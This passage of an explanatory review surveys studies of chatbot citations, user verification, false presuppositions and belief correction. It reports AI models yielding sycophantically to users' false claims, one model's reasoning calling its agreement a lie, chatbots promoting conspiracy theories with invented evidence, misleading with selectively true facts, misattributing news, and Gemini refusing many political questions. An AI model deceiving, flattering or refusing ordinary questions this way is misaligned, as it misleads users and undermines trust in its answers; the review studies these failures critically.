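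SourceCheckup, which Wu and colleagues described in *Nature Communications* in 2025, automatically checks whether the sources cited in medical answers support them. They used it to test seven models on 800 questions. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 percent of responses were not fully supported by their cited sources. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30 percent of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported.

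Those last two figures suggest that unsupported statements tend to appear in the same replies. If each statement independently had a 30 percent chance of lacking support, only 24 percent of four-statement replies would be fully supported, but more than half of GPT-4o's replies were fully supported. A user who finds one bad citation in a reply therefore has some reason to distrust the others.

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published the largest audit of AI assistants' answers about news. According to EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from the participating broadcasters judged more than 3,000 responses on accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45 percent of the responses had at least one significant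 issue and 20 percent had major accuracy problems. Serious sourcing problems affected 31 percent. Gemini did much worse than the other assistants, with significant issues in 76 percent of its responses, largely because of poor sourcing.

The 31 percent figure includes missing attributions as well as misleading and incorrect ones, so it doesn't measure citation precision. The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the study separates several of these faults, including invented links, sources that are hard to open, and syndicated stories credited to the wrong outlet. These faults need different fixes, because software can detect a dead link, but somebody has to read the page to find out whether it supports the claim.

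The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, since the EBU and BBC also used the report to call for publishers to have more control over how AI assistants use their content. The journalists' judgments may still be right, but replication by researchers without such an interest would be valuable. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* notes that the EBU's members wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 the EBU was still quoting the 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), although the assistants had changed a great deal by then.

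Other recent audits found more mixed results. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) describes an early test by Columbia University's Tow Center, which asked AI search tools to identify the source articles of 200 news excerpts. ChatGPT's search tool was completely wrong on 57 percent of the excerpts and Perplexity on 37 percent. The Next Web says these numbers have not improved, but its evidence is Forum AI's study, which asked different questions and scored answers differently.

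*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six newer models and found much higher accuracy on its own news questions. The correlation between how often a model cited sources and how accurate it was was weak and not statistically significant, though a comparison of six models could detect only a very strong one. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7 percent of responses, but ranked third in accuracy at 93.7 percent. GPT-5 ranked second in citations at 97.8 percent and fifth in accuracy at 85.0 percent.

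The number of citations is an even poorer guide. *Sources of Truth* (2026) examined 1,140 answers about mental health from ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews (the AI summaries on its search pages) and Perplexity. In English, all three typically gave 10 to 12 citations, but ChatGPT's average was 32 because a few answers had very long lists. The ten longest lists all came from ChatGPT's answers about medication or treatment guidelines. Few patients will open dozens of pages, so they have to guess which one matters.

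Audits of the same product can also produce very different results. Perplexity gave no citation in 0.3 percent of the mental health answers, but in *What Drives AI Citations?* it gave none in 96 percent of the answers about brands. Most of this difference probably comes from the versions or settings the researchers used, which may not match what an ordinary user sees.

Even a citation that supports a claim may not show where the chatbot got it. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) summarises research that distinguishes the pages a chatbot visits from those it cites, and warns against treating the displayed citations as a full record of the search. This distinction matters to someone investigating how the chatbot went wrong, but not to a user who only wants to check a claim and can use any reliable page that covers it.

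### How often people open a source

Some estimates of click rates come from surveys. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) describes one that asked people in 27 markets how often they click through to news sources, and Press Gazette gives further figures from it. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports a British survey by Ipsos for a publishers' association.

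Other estimates come from recording what people do. Ouyang and Narechania watched 12 students judge the accuracy of chatbot answers. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) uses logs from two tools for researchers, one that finds papers and one that writes reports. Digiday published data from TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI firms for access. In *Google and Bing back one robots.txt rule to opt out*, Rijo (2026) mentions a study of AI Overviews.

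| People or product | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| People who use chatbots for news (Press Gazette) | Said they always or often click through | 42% |
| British ChatGPT users (Reeves) | Said they would click at least one media link | 26% |
| Paper-finding tool (*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*) | Reports on which the user clicked a link | at least 15% |
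| Students using ChatGPT (Ouyang and Narechania) | Recorded clicks on references | about 12% |
| Report-writing tool (*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*) | Recorded click rate | 3.8% to 5.5% |
| Google's AI Overviews, 2026 (Rijo) | Measured click rate | 0.9% |
| AI tools, late 2025 (Digiday) | Measured click rate to publishers' sites | 0.27% |

The rates differ partly because people overstate how often they click, a risk the Reuters Institute acknowledges, and partly because the rates measure different things. If a user reads ten replies with ten links each and clicks one link, the rate is 1 percent per link, 10 percent per reply, and 100 percent in a survey that asks whether the user clicked anything. The Reuters Institute's most quoted figure also depends on who is counted. Of all respondents, 4 percent said they always or often click through from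 chatbots to news sources, compared with 19 percent for search engines, but only 9 percent used chatbots for news at all.

The trend within one measure is more reliable, and TollBit's figure fell from 0.8 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.27 percent in the fourth. TollBit sells a service to publishers who are losing traffic, so independent figures would be useful.

The best evidence that AI answers cause people to open fewer pages comes from an experiment on Google Search. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. On searches that would normally produce an overview, people clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search with the overview and 0.61 times without it. The share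 of searches with no such click was 72 percent with the overview and 54 percent without it. On searches that would not normally produce an overview, the two groups behaved almost identically, so the overviews probably caused the difference.

In a later article, Agarwal and Sen add that the citations inside AI Overviews accounted for only about 8 percent of all clicks. People who visited a site spent no more or less time there, and removing the overviews didn't change how easy people thought it was to find information. The experiment measured visits rather than accuracy, so it can't show whether the people who clicked less ended up with more false beliefs.

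Among people who click through from chatbots for news, 44 percent said they wanted to verify the facts and 43 percent wanted to check the source, according to The Decoder. Both reasons were less common among people who click from search engines or social media. In Ouyang and Narechania's study, students hovered over ChatGPT's references about 22 percent of the time, nearly twice as often as they clicked. A preview may therefore reach people who won't leave the page, although the study was small and hovering doesn't prove that someone read anything.

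Many users question the chatbot instead of opening a source. In Biswas and Lin's data, users asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer, after 28.7 percent of replies. Both reactions were more common after replies that included a web address. Chatbots may give links on the topics people already question most, so the links may not cause the skepticism. The data don't record clicks, so some users who seemed to accept an answer may have checked it elsewhere. Users who ask the chatbot "are you sure?" are relying on the same system that made any error.

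Such questions came disproportionately from a minority of conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most skeptical tenth questioned or disputed more than 70 percent of the replies. A developer who looked only at the average would miss people who repeatedly ask for a source and may never get one.

### Clicking to verify

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether giving people a way to check an answer makes them less trusting. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant, which then gave them false information, some of it absurd, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. The assistant was more conversational with some people than with others. One group had no way to verify the answer, another saw only a small icon warning that it might be incorrect, a third had to click a verification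 button to continue, and a fourth could choose whether to click it. The button led to a check of whether evidence backed the answer.

People trusted the more conversational assistant more. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that trust fell only among people who clicked the verification icon, not among those who merely saw it. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did so, a far higher rate than for ordinary links. But these people knew they were testing something, and they saw one answer with one prominent button.

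The comparison between people who clicked and people who didn't has a serious weakness, because those who clicked may have been more skeptical from the start. Suppose half the participants would rate the assistant's credibility at 4 out of 10 and the other half at 6, and only the first half click. Even if checking had no effect, people who clicked would average 4, compared with 5 in the group without a button, so verification would appear to have lowered trust by a point.

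The compulsory button avoids this problem, because the researchers decided at random who had to click it. A fair test of either button compares everyone who was given it, including people who ignored the optional one, with everyone who had no button. If clicking the optional button lowers credibility by 2 points and half the group clicks, the group's average falls by 1 point, which is the benefit a developer could expect from adding the button. McVerry's account doesn't separate the results for the two buttons, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. Some effect is very plausible, since the check told people whether evidence supported the answer.

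All the answers in the experiment were false, so lower trust was always an improvement. With a mostly accurate assistant, a compulsory check would take up every user's time and usually confirm what they had just read.

### What sources do to reliance

Biswas and Lin note that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust when the support is weak. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with 308 people in which participants relied less on a chatbot's wrong answers when these came with sources. Adding an explanation made participants rely more on an answer whether it was right or wrong.

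*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, by Ding and colleagues (2025), found a harmful effect of citations, which raised trust in a chatbot's answers even when they were random pages. People saw answers with no citations, one or five. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though this comparison has the same self-selection problem as Liao and Sundar's. The two experiments are compatible if people who never open a citation treat it as a sign of quality, while those who open it can discover the error.

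What people see when they open a source also matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 Americans to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a second AI.

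The last two rows of the table are not in the study, but its averages imply them. If people accept a share $r$ of the right answers and $w$ of the wrong ones, then

$$\text{acceptance} = 0.7r + 0.3w, \qquad \text{accuracy} = 0.7r + 0.3(1-w)$$

and solving the two equations gives both shares.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
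| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but the kinds of mistake they made differed greatly. People who read the AI's explanation were fast and accepted nearly every right answer, but they also accepted more than half of the wrong ones. Irons and colleagues found that this group was significantly worse at catching errors than either of the others.

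The test was unfavorable to AI explanations because the researchers told the second AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that it would check whether the answer was correct. The second AI sometimes rejected a wrong answer despite its instructions. An AI told to look for errors, or to give the case for and against, would probably have misled fewer people. The result still counts against letting a chatbot vouch for its own claims, since a chatbot that explains why it was right does much the same thing as the second AI.

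The three paragraphs worked well for simple facts, such as where a study took place. For lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article, people did best with the full text, though its advantage over the paragraphs was not statistically significant. People who saw only the paragraphs seem to have rejected some right answers because the evidence they needed was elsewhere in the article.

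Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who hadn't opened the material, so their results describe only readers who open it. Suppose one in ten chatbot users opens a linked page, and those who do catch 74 percent of the errors, as the full-article group did. Users overall would catch about 7 percent. Now suppose the chatbot shows the relevant passage under the claim instead, half of users read it, and those readers catch 81 percent. Users overall would catch about 40 percent. The catch rates come from the experiment and the reading rates are assumed, but the calculation shows why putting the evidence in the reply could matter more than improving the page behind the link. The link should stay beside the passage for users who need the rest of the page.

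## Replying when the user brings the unverified claim

Doubtful claims can come from users as well as chatbots. Suppose the magnesium user tells a friend about the Danish trial, and the friend asks another chatbot, "Why does magnesium make people fall asleep a third faster?" The claim is now a presupposition, something the speaker takes for granted without stating it.

*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of loaded political questions, explains that a false presupposition can become part of a conversation's common ground if the chatbot answers without objecting. Common ground is the knowledge and beliefs that people in a conversation assume they share. The study cites research in which language models were 77.5 percent less likely than people to take steps to establish it.

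A checker that reads only the reply can miss an unverified claim in the user's question. The chatbot might accurately explain to the friend how magnesium affects nerve cells and never mention the one-third figure, but the friend would take the answer as confirmation. A reminder system therefore has to extract claims from the question as well.

### Five replies to one question

Suppose a fire has destroyed the records office in a fictional town, and a user asks, "Why did the mayor have the records office burned down?" The chatbot could reply in five ways.

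| Reply | Example | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | "The office held contracts that could have embarrassed the mayor." | The presupposition is true, or the user wants fiction |
| Present both sides | "Some residents blame the mayor, while the fire service blames a heater." | Good sources disagree |
| Flag as unproven | "I found no evidence that the mayor was involved. The fire service hasn't announced a cause." | The evidence does not settle the claim |
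| Correct with evidence | "The mayor didn't. The fire service traced the fire to a faulty heater, and here is its report." | Good evidence shows that the claim is false |
| Refuse | "I can't discuss local politicians." | Any answer would help someone do harm |

The reply that accepts the claim never states that the mayor ordered the fire, but it makes sense only if the mayor did. Presenting both sides here would give a rumour the same standing as an investigation, though that approach would suit a dispute between two forensic teams.

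On the first morning, nobody knows the cause of the fire, so the chatbot should flag the claim as unproven. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes a practical way to handle such events. The researchers tested it on the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk, both of which happened after the models' training data ended. They gave each model a list of confirmed facts, debunked claims and open questions, such as the gunman's motive. The cause of the fire would be listed as an open question until the fire service reported on it.

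Refusing avoids repeating the rumour but leaves the user believing it. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), developers changed their chatbots after August 2024 to decline fewer questions and to search the web. Both changes made the chatbots more useful and accurate on some questions but led them to spread more falsehoods on others. Refusing is right for some questions, such as where the mayor's children go to school.

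Some beliefs cannot be tested against evidence. The user may reply that the fire service's report is part of the cover-up, and say the same about any further evidence. The chatbot can still check whether the mayor controls the fire service. It should then explain that no evidence could count against the wider belief as the user has stated it, and ask what would change the user's mind. If the user instead believes that the fire was a punishment from God, the chatbot has no evidence for or against that and no reason to argue, though it can still say that a heater started the fire.

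### Nine conspiracy theories and seven chatbots

In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) examined which of these replies chatbots give. In November 2024, they asked two versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Perplexity, and Grok-2 Mini in its normal and "Fun" modes scripted questions about nine conspiracy theories. Five were old: chemtrails, the assassination of John F. Kennedy, 9/11 as an inside job, Barack Obama's birthplace, and the "Great Replacement" of white populations. The other four were in the news, including claims that Democrats controlled Hurricane Milton and that Trump had staged the attempt on his life.

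The questions came from a "casually curious" user who might have heard a rumour and wanted to know more. Some were neutral, and others assumed the theory was true, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" The researchers coded each reply for ten features, and a reply could have several. The features were describing the theory, countering it with facts, referring to verified sources, avoiding an answer, presenting both sides, staying non-committal, showing empathy, expressing disapproval, playing down the theory's seriousness, and encouraging the user to investigate it further. Two coders agreed well on most features but less well on disapproval.

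All the chatbots tended to describe the theory and counter it with facts, Perplexity most consistently. Copilot often gave facts without directing users to verified sources. Grok presented both sides far more than the others, especially in Fun Mode, where it joked about whether Trump had rigged the 2024 election and stayed non-committal. When asked about 9/11, Grok said it had debunked the inside-job theory, then listed websites promoting that theory.

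Gemini gave a stock refusal to 36 questions, mostly political ones, which is about 40 percent of the roughly 90 it was asked. The figure of 90 questions per chatbot is an estimate based on the coders' first shared sample of 63 replies, which was about a tenth of the total.

The chatbots' replies varied as much by conspiracy theory as by chatbot. They countered claims about 9/11, Obama's birthplace, chemtrails and the hurricane most firmly, and most often showed disapproval of the Great Replacement and of the claim that Haitian immigrants were eating pets. On Kennedy's assassination, they usually presented several possibilities without committing to one. FitzGerald and colleagues accept that questions remain about the assassination, but they worry that belief in one conspiracy theory makes people more open to others. A better reply would separate the open questions from the claim that the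 CIA killed Kennedy, which lacks evidence.

The researchers suspect that companies write safeguards topic by topic, and suggest that chatbots should instead recognise conspiratorial styles of questioning on any topic. This would help with new rumours, but a question's style doesn't show whether its premise is false, so the chatbot still has to check the claim. Someone who asked in 1973 why the White House was covering up Watergate would have sounded conspiratorial, but there was a cover-up.

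### Newer audits of claims in the news

All of those models are now obsolete, and newer chatbots have been tested mainly on false news stories. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 test, run with NewsGuard, of six chatbots with web access. The researchers asked one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six pointed out the false premise.

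A reply counted as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed this test on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. It attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Readers may stop before they get that far. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" replies gave useful context and links.

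NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 percent of the time in January. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* counts a reply as misinformation if it repeats the claim with only a note of caution. The two tests used different claims and scoring, so they don't show whether chatbots improved between January and July.

Full Fact published a test in August 2026 that followed claims as they spread. From February, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before publishing their article. They asked again afterwards to see whether the article had changed the answers. In the first five months, they found 39 major errors.

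The published list has 33 entries from before the articles appeared and six from after. Many entries cover more than one model, so there were more than 39 wrong answers. Of the 33 earlier entries, 27 concern images or videos. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane and later corrected themselves. Two Gemini models still said a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission was real after Full Fact had debunked it.

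Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. Google objected that the test used outdated models, which is fair for Gemini 2.5 but not for 3.1 Pro, which also made errors. OpenAI objected that the test did not use the ordinary ChatGPT app and that the prompts linked to social media posts instead of supplying the images. These differences may explain some of the errors but don't excuse them, because a chatbot that can't see an image should say so. In its later ten-week benchmark, Full Fact found that no model repeated the core misinformation behind some of its more sensitive civic questions.

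### Missing false assumptions and rejecting true ones

Larger benchmarks vary how strongly the user assumes the claim. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into questions at five strengths. At the weakest level, the user only asked about the claim, and at the strongest, the user demanded an article with evidence for it. Models that reasoned before answering failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of the false claims overall, and 37 to 70 percent at the strongest level.

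In FitzGerald and colleagues' audit, by contrast, chatbots countered the conspiracy theory slightly more often after leading questions (78 percent) than after neutral ones (73 percent). Famous conspiracy theories are probably easier to recognise than obscure false claims, and the chatbots didn't have to supply supporting articles.

Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 failures by two open models. In 57 percent, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning, yet its final answer supported the false claim. A system that monitored the reasoning could have flagged some of those claims. The tests date from December 2025, so newer models may do better.

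A chatbot can also challenge claims that are true. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested methods for catching false presuppositions on four benchmarks. The methods that caught more false presuppositions generally also rejected more true ones. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 96 percent of the false presuppositions in questions about cancer but accepted only 31 percent of the true ones. On simpler facts from Wikidata, the figures were 94 percent and 76 percent.

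The researchers classified 100 real chatbot questions and found a false presupposition in about 13. If those rates applied to 100 questions with one presupposition each, the cancer checker would make about 12 justified corrections and 60 unjustified ones. Even the checker for simpler facts would make about 12 justified and 21 unjustified.

To compare methods in realistic use, Wang and colleagues weighted their scores by the same 13 percent:

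$$\text{overall} = 0.13F + 0.87T$$

Here $F$ is the average score on questions with false presuppositions and $T$ is the average on the rest, both from 1 to 5. Simply asking the model to answer scored best. Suppose this plain method scores 2 on questions with false presuppositions and 4.8 on the rest, while a suspicious method scores 4.5 and 3.8. Their overall scores are then 4.44 and 3.89.

However, this formula treats a missed falsehood as no worse than a needless correction. In the example, the suspicious method would be better if a missed falsehood did more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a needless correction, as it easily could in questions about cancer. Lay people may also bring more false assumptions to medical questions than to everyday ones.

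Wang and colleagues fault checkers that reject claims they can't prove. If a search fails to verify a user's claim, the chatbot should at most flag the claim, not correct it, as with its own claims.

### Warmth and agreement

Chatbots also tend to agree with what users believe, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies in real conversations to sound warmer, then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the edited conversations. They compared the warm models with the originals on trivia, common falsehoods, disinformation and medical questions.

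Training models to be warmer raised their error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London," and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. A message such as "I've barely slept and I feel awful, but magnesium will fix it, won't it?" combines both risks.

The researchers also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining alone doesn't explain the warm models' errors. These are old models, and the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones. But the warm models did about as well as the originals on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who makes a chatbot friendlier should retest it with questions from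 unhappy users who are wrong.

### Corrections that fade in a long conversation

A chatbot may correct the user once but stop after the user objects. It might reply, "I understand why the timing looks suspicious", and a few messages later, "The mayor did have a lot to gain." It still has not said that the mayor ordered the fire, but it no longer corrects the claim.

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, used 100 questions containing false presuppositions to test whether a chatbot would maintain its correction when the user disputed it. Another language model played the user, who never accepted the correction and offered a new argument each time, for up to 25 turns. A conversation counted as a collapse when the chatbot stated the false claim as a general truth.

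| Model | No correction in the first reply | Collapsed within 5 turns | Collapsed within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% |

The collapse figures include conversations where the first reply lacked the correction. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged all the replies, which may have biased its own result. A human checker agreed with 86 percent of a sample of its verdicts on these questions.

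Models that gave in to the user often still had the right answer in their reasoning. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect metal, but on turn 12 it agreed with the user that they weigh cars. Its reasoning described this agreement as a lie and included a plan for a corrective note, but the note was missing from the reply. Among models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the correct position still appeared in the reasoning in 50 to 89 percent of the collapses they analysed. Emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with weakening.

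Few people argue with a chatbot for 25 turns, so the five-turn figures are more relevant to ordinary use, and they are already bad. One remedy is to keep the verdict outside the conversation and have a separate checker compare each new reply with it. The checker receives only the claim and the evidence, so the user's insistence can't influence it. It should reopen the question if the user supplies new evidence, such as a second fire report.

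### Is correcting users paternalistic or politically slanted?

Some users will feel that a chatbot shouldn't correct beliefs they didn't ask about, and they are sometimes right. A novelist who wants a plot about a corrupt mayor doesn't need a fact-check, and a user who asks why people believe a rumour has not endorsed it. Tone can also be a problem. In FitzGerald and colleagues' audit, Perplexity told one user that it "must firmly correct a misconception", which sounds like a reprimand to someone who was only curious.

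But agreeing with a false claim to be polite doesn't respect the user's autonomy, because people need accurate information to make their own choices. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) separately scores two things that the objection tends to merge: whether a chatbot's judgments follow the evidence, and whether it acknowledges the user's feelings and leaves decisions to them. If a user says that friends humiliated them for believing the Earth is flat, a good reply sympathises about the humiliation and still says that the Earth is round.

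Current models have difficulty balancing accuracy with warmth. In simulated conversations with five user messages each, the eight models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested tended to yield to the user. When instructed to prioritise accuracy, they became cold and dismissive. Developers should therefore measure both accuracy and warmth, because a test of accuracy alone would show only the improvement.

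The charge of political slant is harder to dismiss. The opinion site Issues & Insights (2026) asked four chatbots 100 questions each. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude repeated more falsehoods from the left than from the right, while Grok did the opposite. The result depends heavily on which questions the site chose and what it counted as false, so it is weak evidence by itself. However, FitzGerald and colleagues similarly found that chatbots were less thorough in countering the claims that Trump had staged the attempt on his life or rigged the 2024 election than in countering the claims about Obama's birthplace.

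That difference may have little to do with politics. The Obama theory was more than a decade old and thoroughly debunked, the Trump theories were only weeks or months old, and Gemini refused many questions about elections. To separate these explanations, an auditor could pair false claims from the left and right that are equally old and well debunked, and compare how often chatbots correct each. The audit should also include true claims that embarrass each side, because a chatbot could also be biased by requiring more proof for one side's true claims.

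## Whether flags, facts and source referrals change beliefs

A user who believes a rumour that the mayor is to blame for a fire may thank the chatbot for correcting it and still believe it. Researchers therefore have to measure users' beliefs to find out whether a flag, link or correction changed them.

### Measuring a change of belief

Researchers usually ask people to rate how likely a claim is to be true, from 0 to 100, before and after they see a message. In studies that admit only firm believers, the drop between the two ratings can overstate the message's effect. Some people qualify because their first rating was high by chance, so the second ratings tend to be lower even if the message had no effect. This is called regression to the mean.

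In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had some believers in conspiracy theories talk to a chatbot about their theory, while a control group talked to it about firefighters, American medicine, or cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points in the first group and 1.4 in the control group, so arguing about the theory accounts for about 13 points of the drop.

A rating taken a minute later can't show whether the change lasts. *Just the Facts* cites an earlier experiment by the same team in which the reduction lasted for two months, but most of the studies below have no delayed follow-up. Many also use only false claims, so they can't measure discernment.

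Trust in the chatbot is a poor substitute for any of these measures. In Spearing and colleagues' study, explaining AI's faults lowered trust but did not significantly change how far people accepted a misleading article. People can also trust AI more after a chatbot has misled them.

### Chatbots that argue for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it, and only those with ratings between 25 and 75 continued. They then talked, typically for five to ten minutes, with a chatbot that the researchers had randomly assigned to promote or debunk the theory. In all but the third experiment, the researchers allowed the chatbot to invent evidence.

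| Chatbot | Belief after promotion | Belief after debunking | False claims during promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

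In the first two experiments, promotion and debunking moved average belief by about the same amount, but debunking produced more large changes. With the safeguards removed, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points after debunking, compared with 7 percent after promotion. Standard GPT-4o was nearly as persuasive as the version without safeguards because it almost always agreed to promote the theory. The fourth experiment also tested GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory whatever its instructions. Belief fell by 14.0 points among people it was supposed to convince of the theory.

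People in the first experiment reported more trust in AI afterwards, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale if the chatbot had promoted the theory and 0.37 if it had debunked it. They also rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger. (A pooled analysis later in the paper reports better ratings after debunking, which conflicts with the abstract.)

After the misleading conversations, participants read a notice that the chatbot might have used false information. They then talked to a second chatbot, which had the transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. With standard GPT-4o, belief fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below where it had started.

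This is good evidence that one chatbot can undo a false belief that another has just created. But the correction came within minutes, from a system that had access to what the first chatbot had said. It also came with an admission of possible deception, and the experiments can't separate the effect of that admission from that of the rebuttals. Participants did not rate their beliefs again weeks later.

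The fourth experiment also asked people to draft a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. Debunking lowered the proportion who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion raised it by no more than 8.8 points with any model, even though it changed private belief about as much as debunking did. A change in belief therefore doesn't reliably predict what people will do.

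### Misleading people with accurate statements

The instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6, partly because the model stopped cooperating. In 14.8 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not try to, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. If $x$ is the average change in the others, then

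$$0.148 \times (-14.4) + 0.852\,x = 4.55$$

and $x$ is about 7.8 points. So when the model did argue for the theory, it kept roughly two thirds of its original effect. By this estimate, the conversations where it did not try account for a little under half of the reduction and weaker arguments for the rest, although Costello and colleagues credit mainly the former.

The remaining persuasion did not depend on many false statements. Each conversation contained about 12 checkable claims, and 5.9 percent of claims were false, so the average conversation contained fewer than one false claim. These figures are approximate because another AI system rated the claims. The model could still select suggestive facts, leave out context and combine true statements to imply a false conclusion, which researchers call paltering.

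For example, a chatbot could say three true things about the fictional town: the records office held the mayor's contracts, the mayor had cut its fire-safety budget, and the fire started two days before an audit. A checker that examined these claims one at a time would pass all three, but the reader would still conclude that the mayor ordered the fire. The checker also has to write out the conclusion the facts suggest and check it.

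### Facts do most of the work

*Just the Facts* removed one component of debunking conversations at a time to try to identify what makes them effective. Its 2,193 participants were believers, with an average starting rating of about 81.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | |
| Ordinary debunking | 10.9 |
| Chatbot informs without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
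| Replies half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| User knows the chatbot will try to persuade | 9.1 |
| Chatbot persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | |
| Ordinary debunking | 14.6 |
| One tailored message | 11.8 |
| Conversation on an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, removing facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. It could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so the other ingredients may still matter somewhat. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but the effect was still 10.7 points among those with fairly low trust.

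The version without facts is the closest these experiments come to testing a bare flag. The chatbot still said the theory was false, but then relied on stories, analogies and sympathy for the people affected. Subtracting the 1.4-point fall in the other experiment's control group leaves a fall of about 2.4 points. This is a rough guide to the effect of a real flag, which is one line long and doesn't appeal to emotion.

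The single-message result is more encouraging for reminders, which are usually one short passage. Measured against the control group, the single message had an estimated 79 percent of the full conversation's effect. However, the chatbot wrote that message after reading why the person believed the theory. A reminder can't be tailored to what every reader is thinking, but it can address the evidence offered in the reply. A flag on the magnesium reply could discuss the supposed trial directly, since the trial is the most likely reason for believing the 31 percent figure.

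### Detail and confidence

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, tested how the wording of an answer affects belief. They asked 304 people to rate 12 factual claims and 12 opinions before and after reading an AI response. The responses were either brief or detailed, and hedged, neutral or emphatic. The researchers measured movement towards the AI's position as

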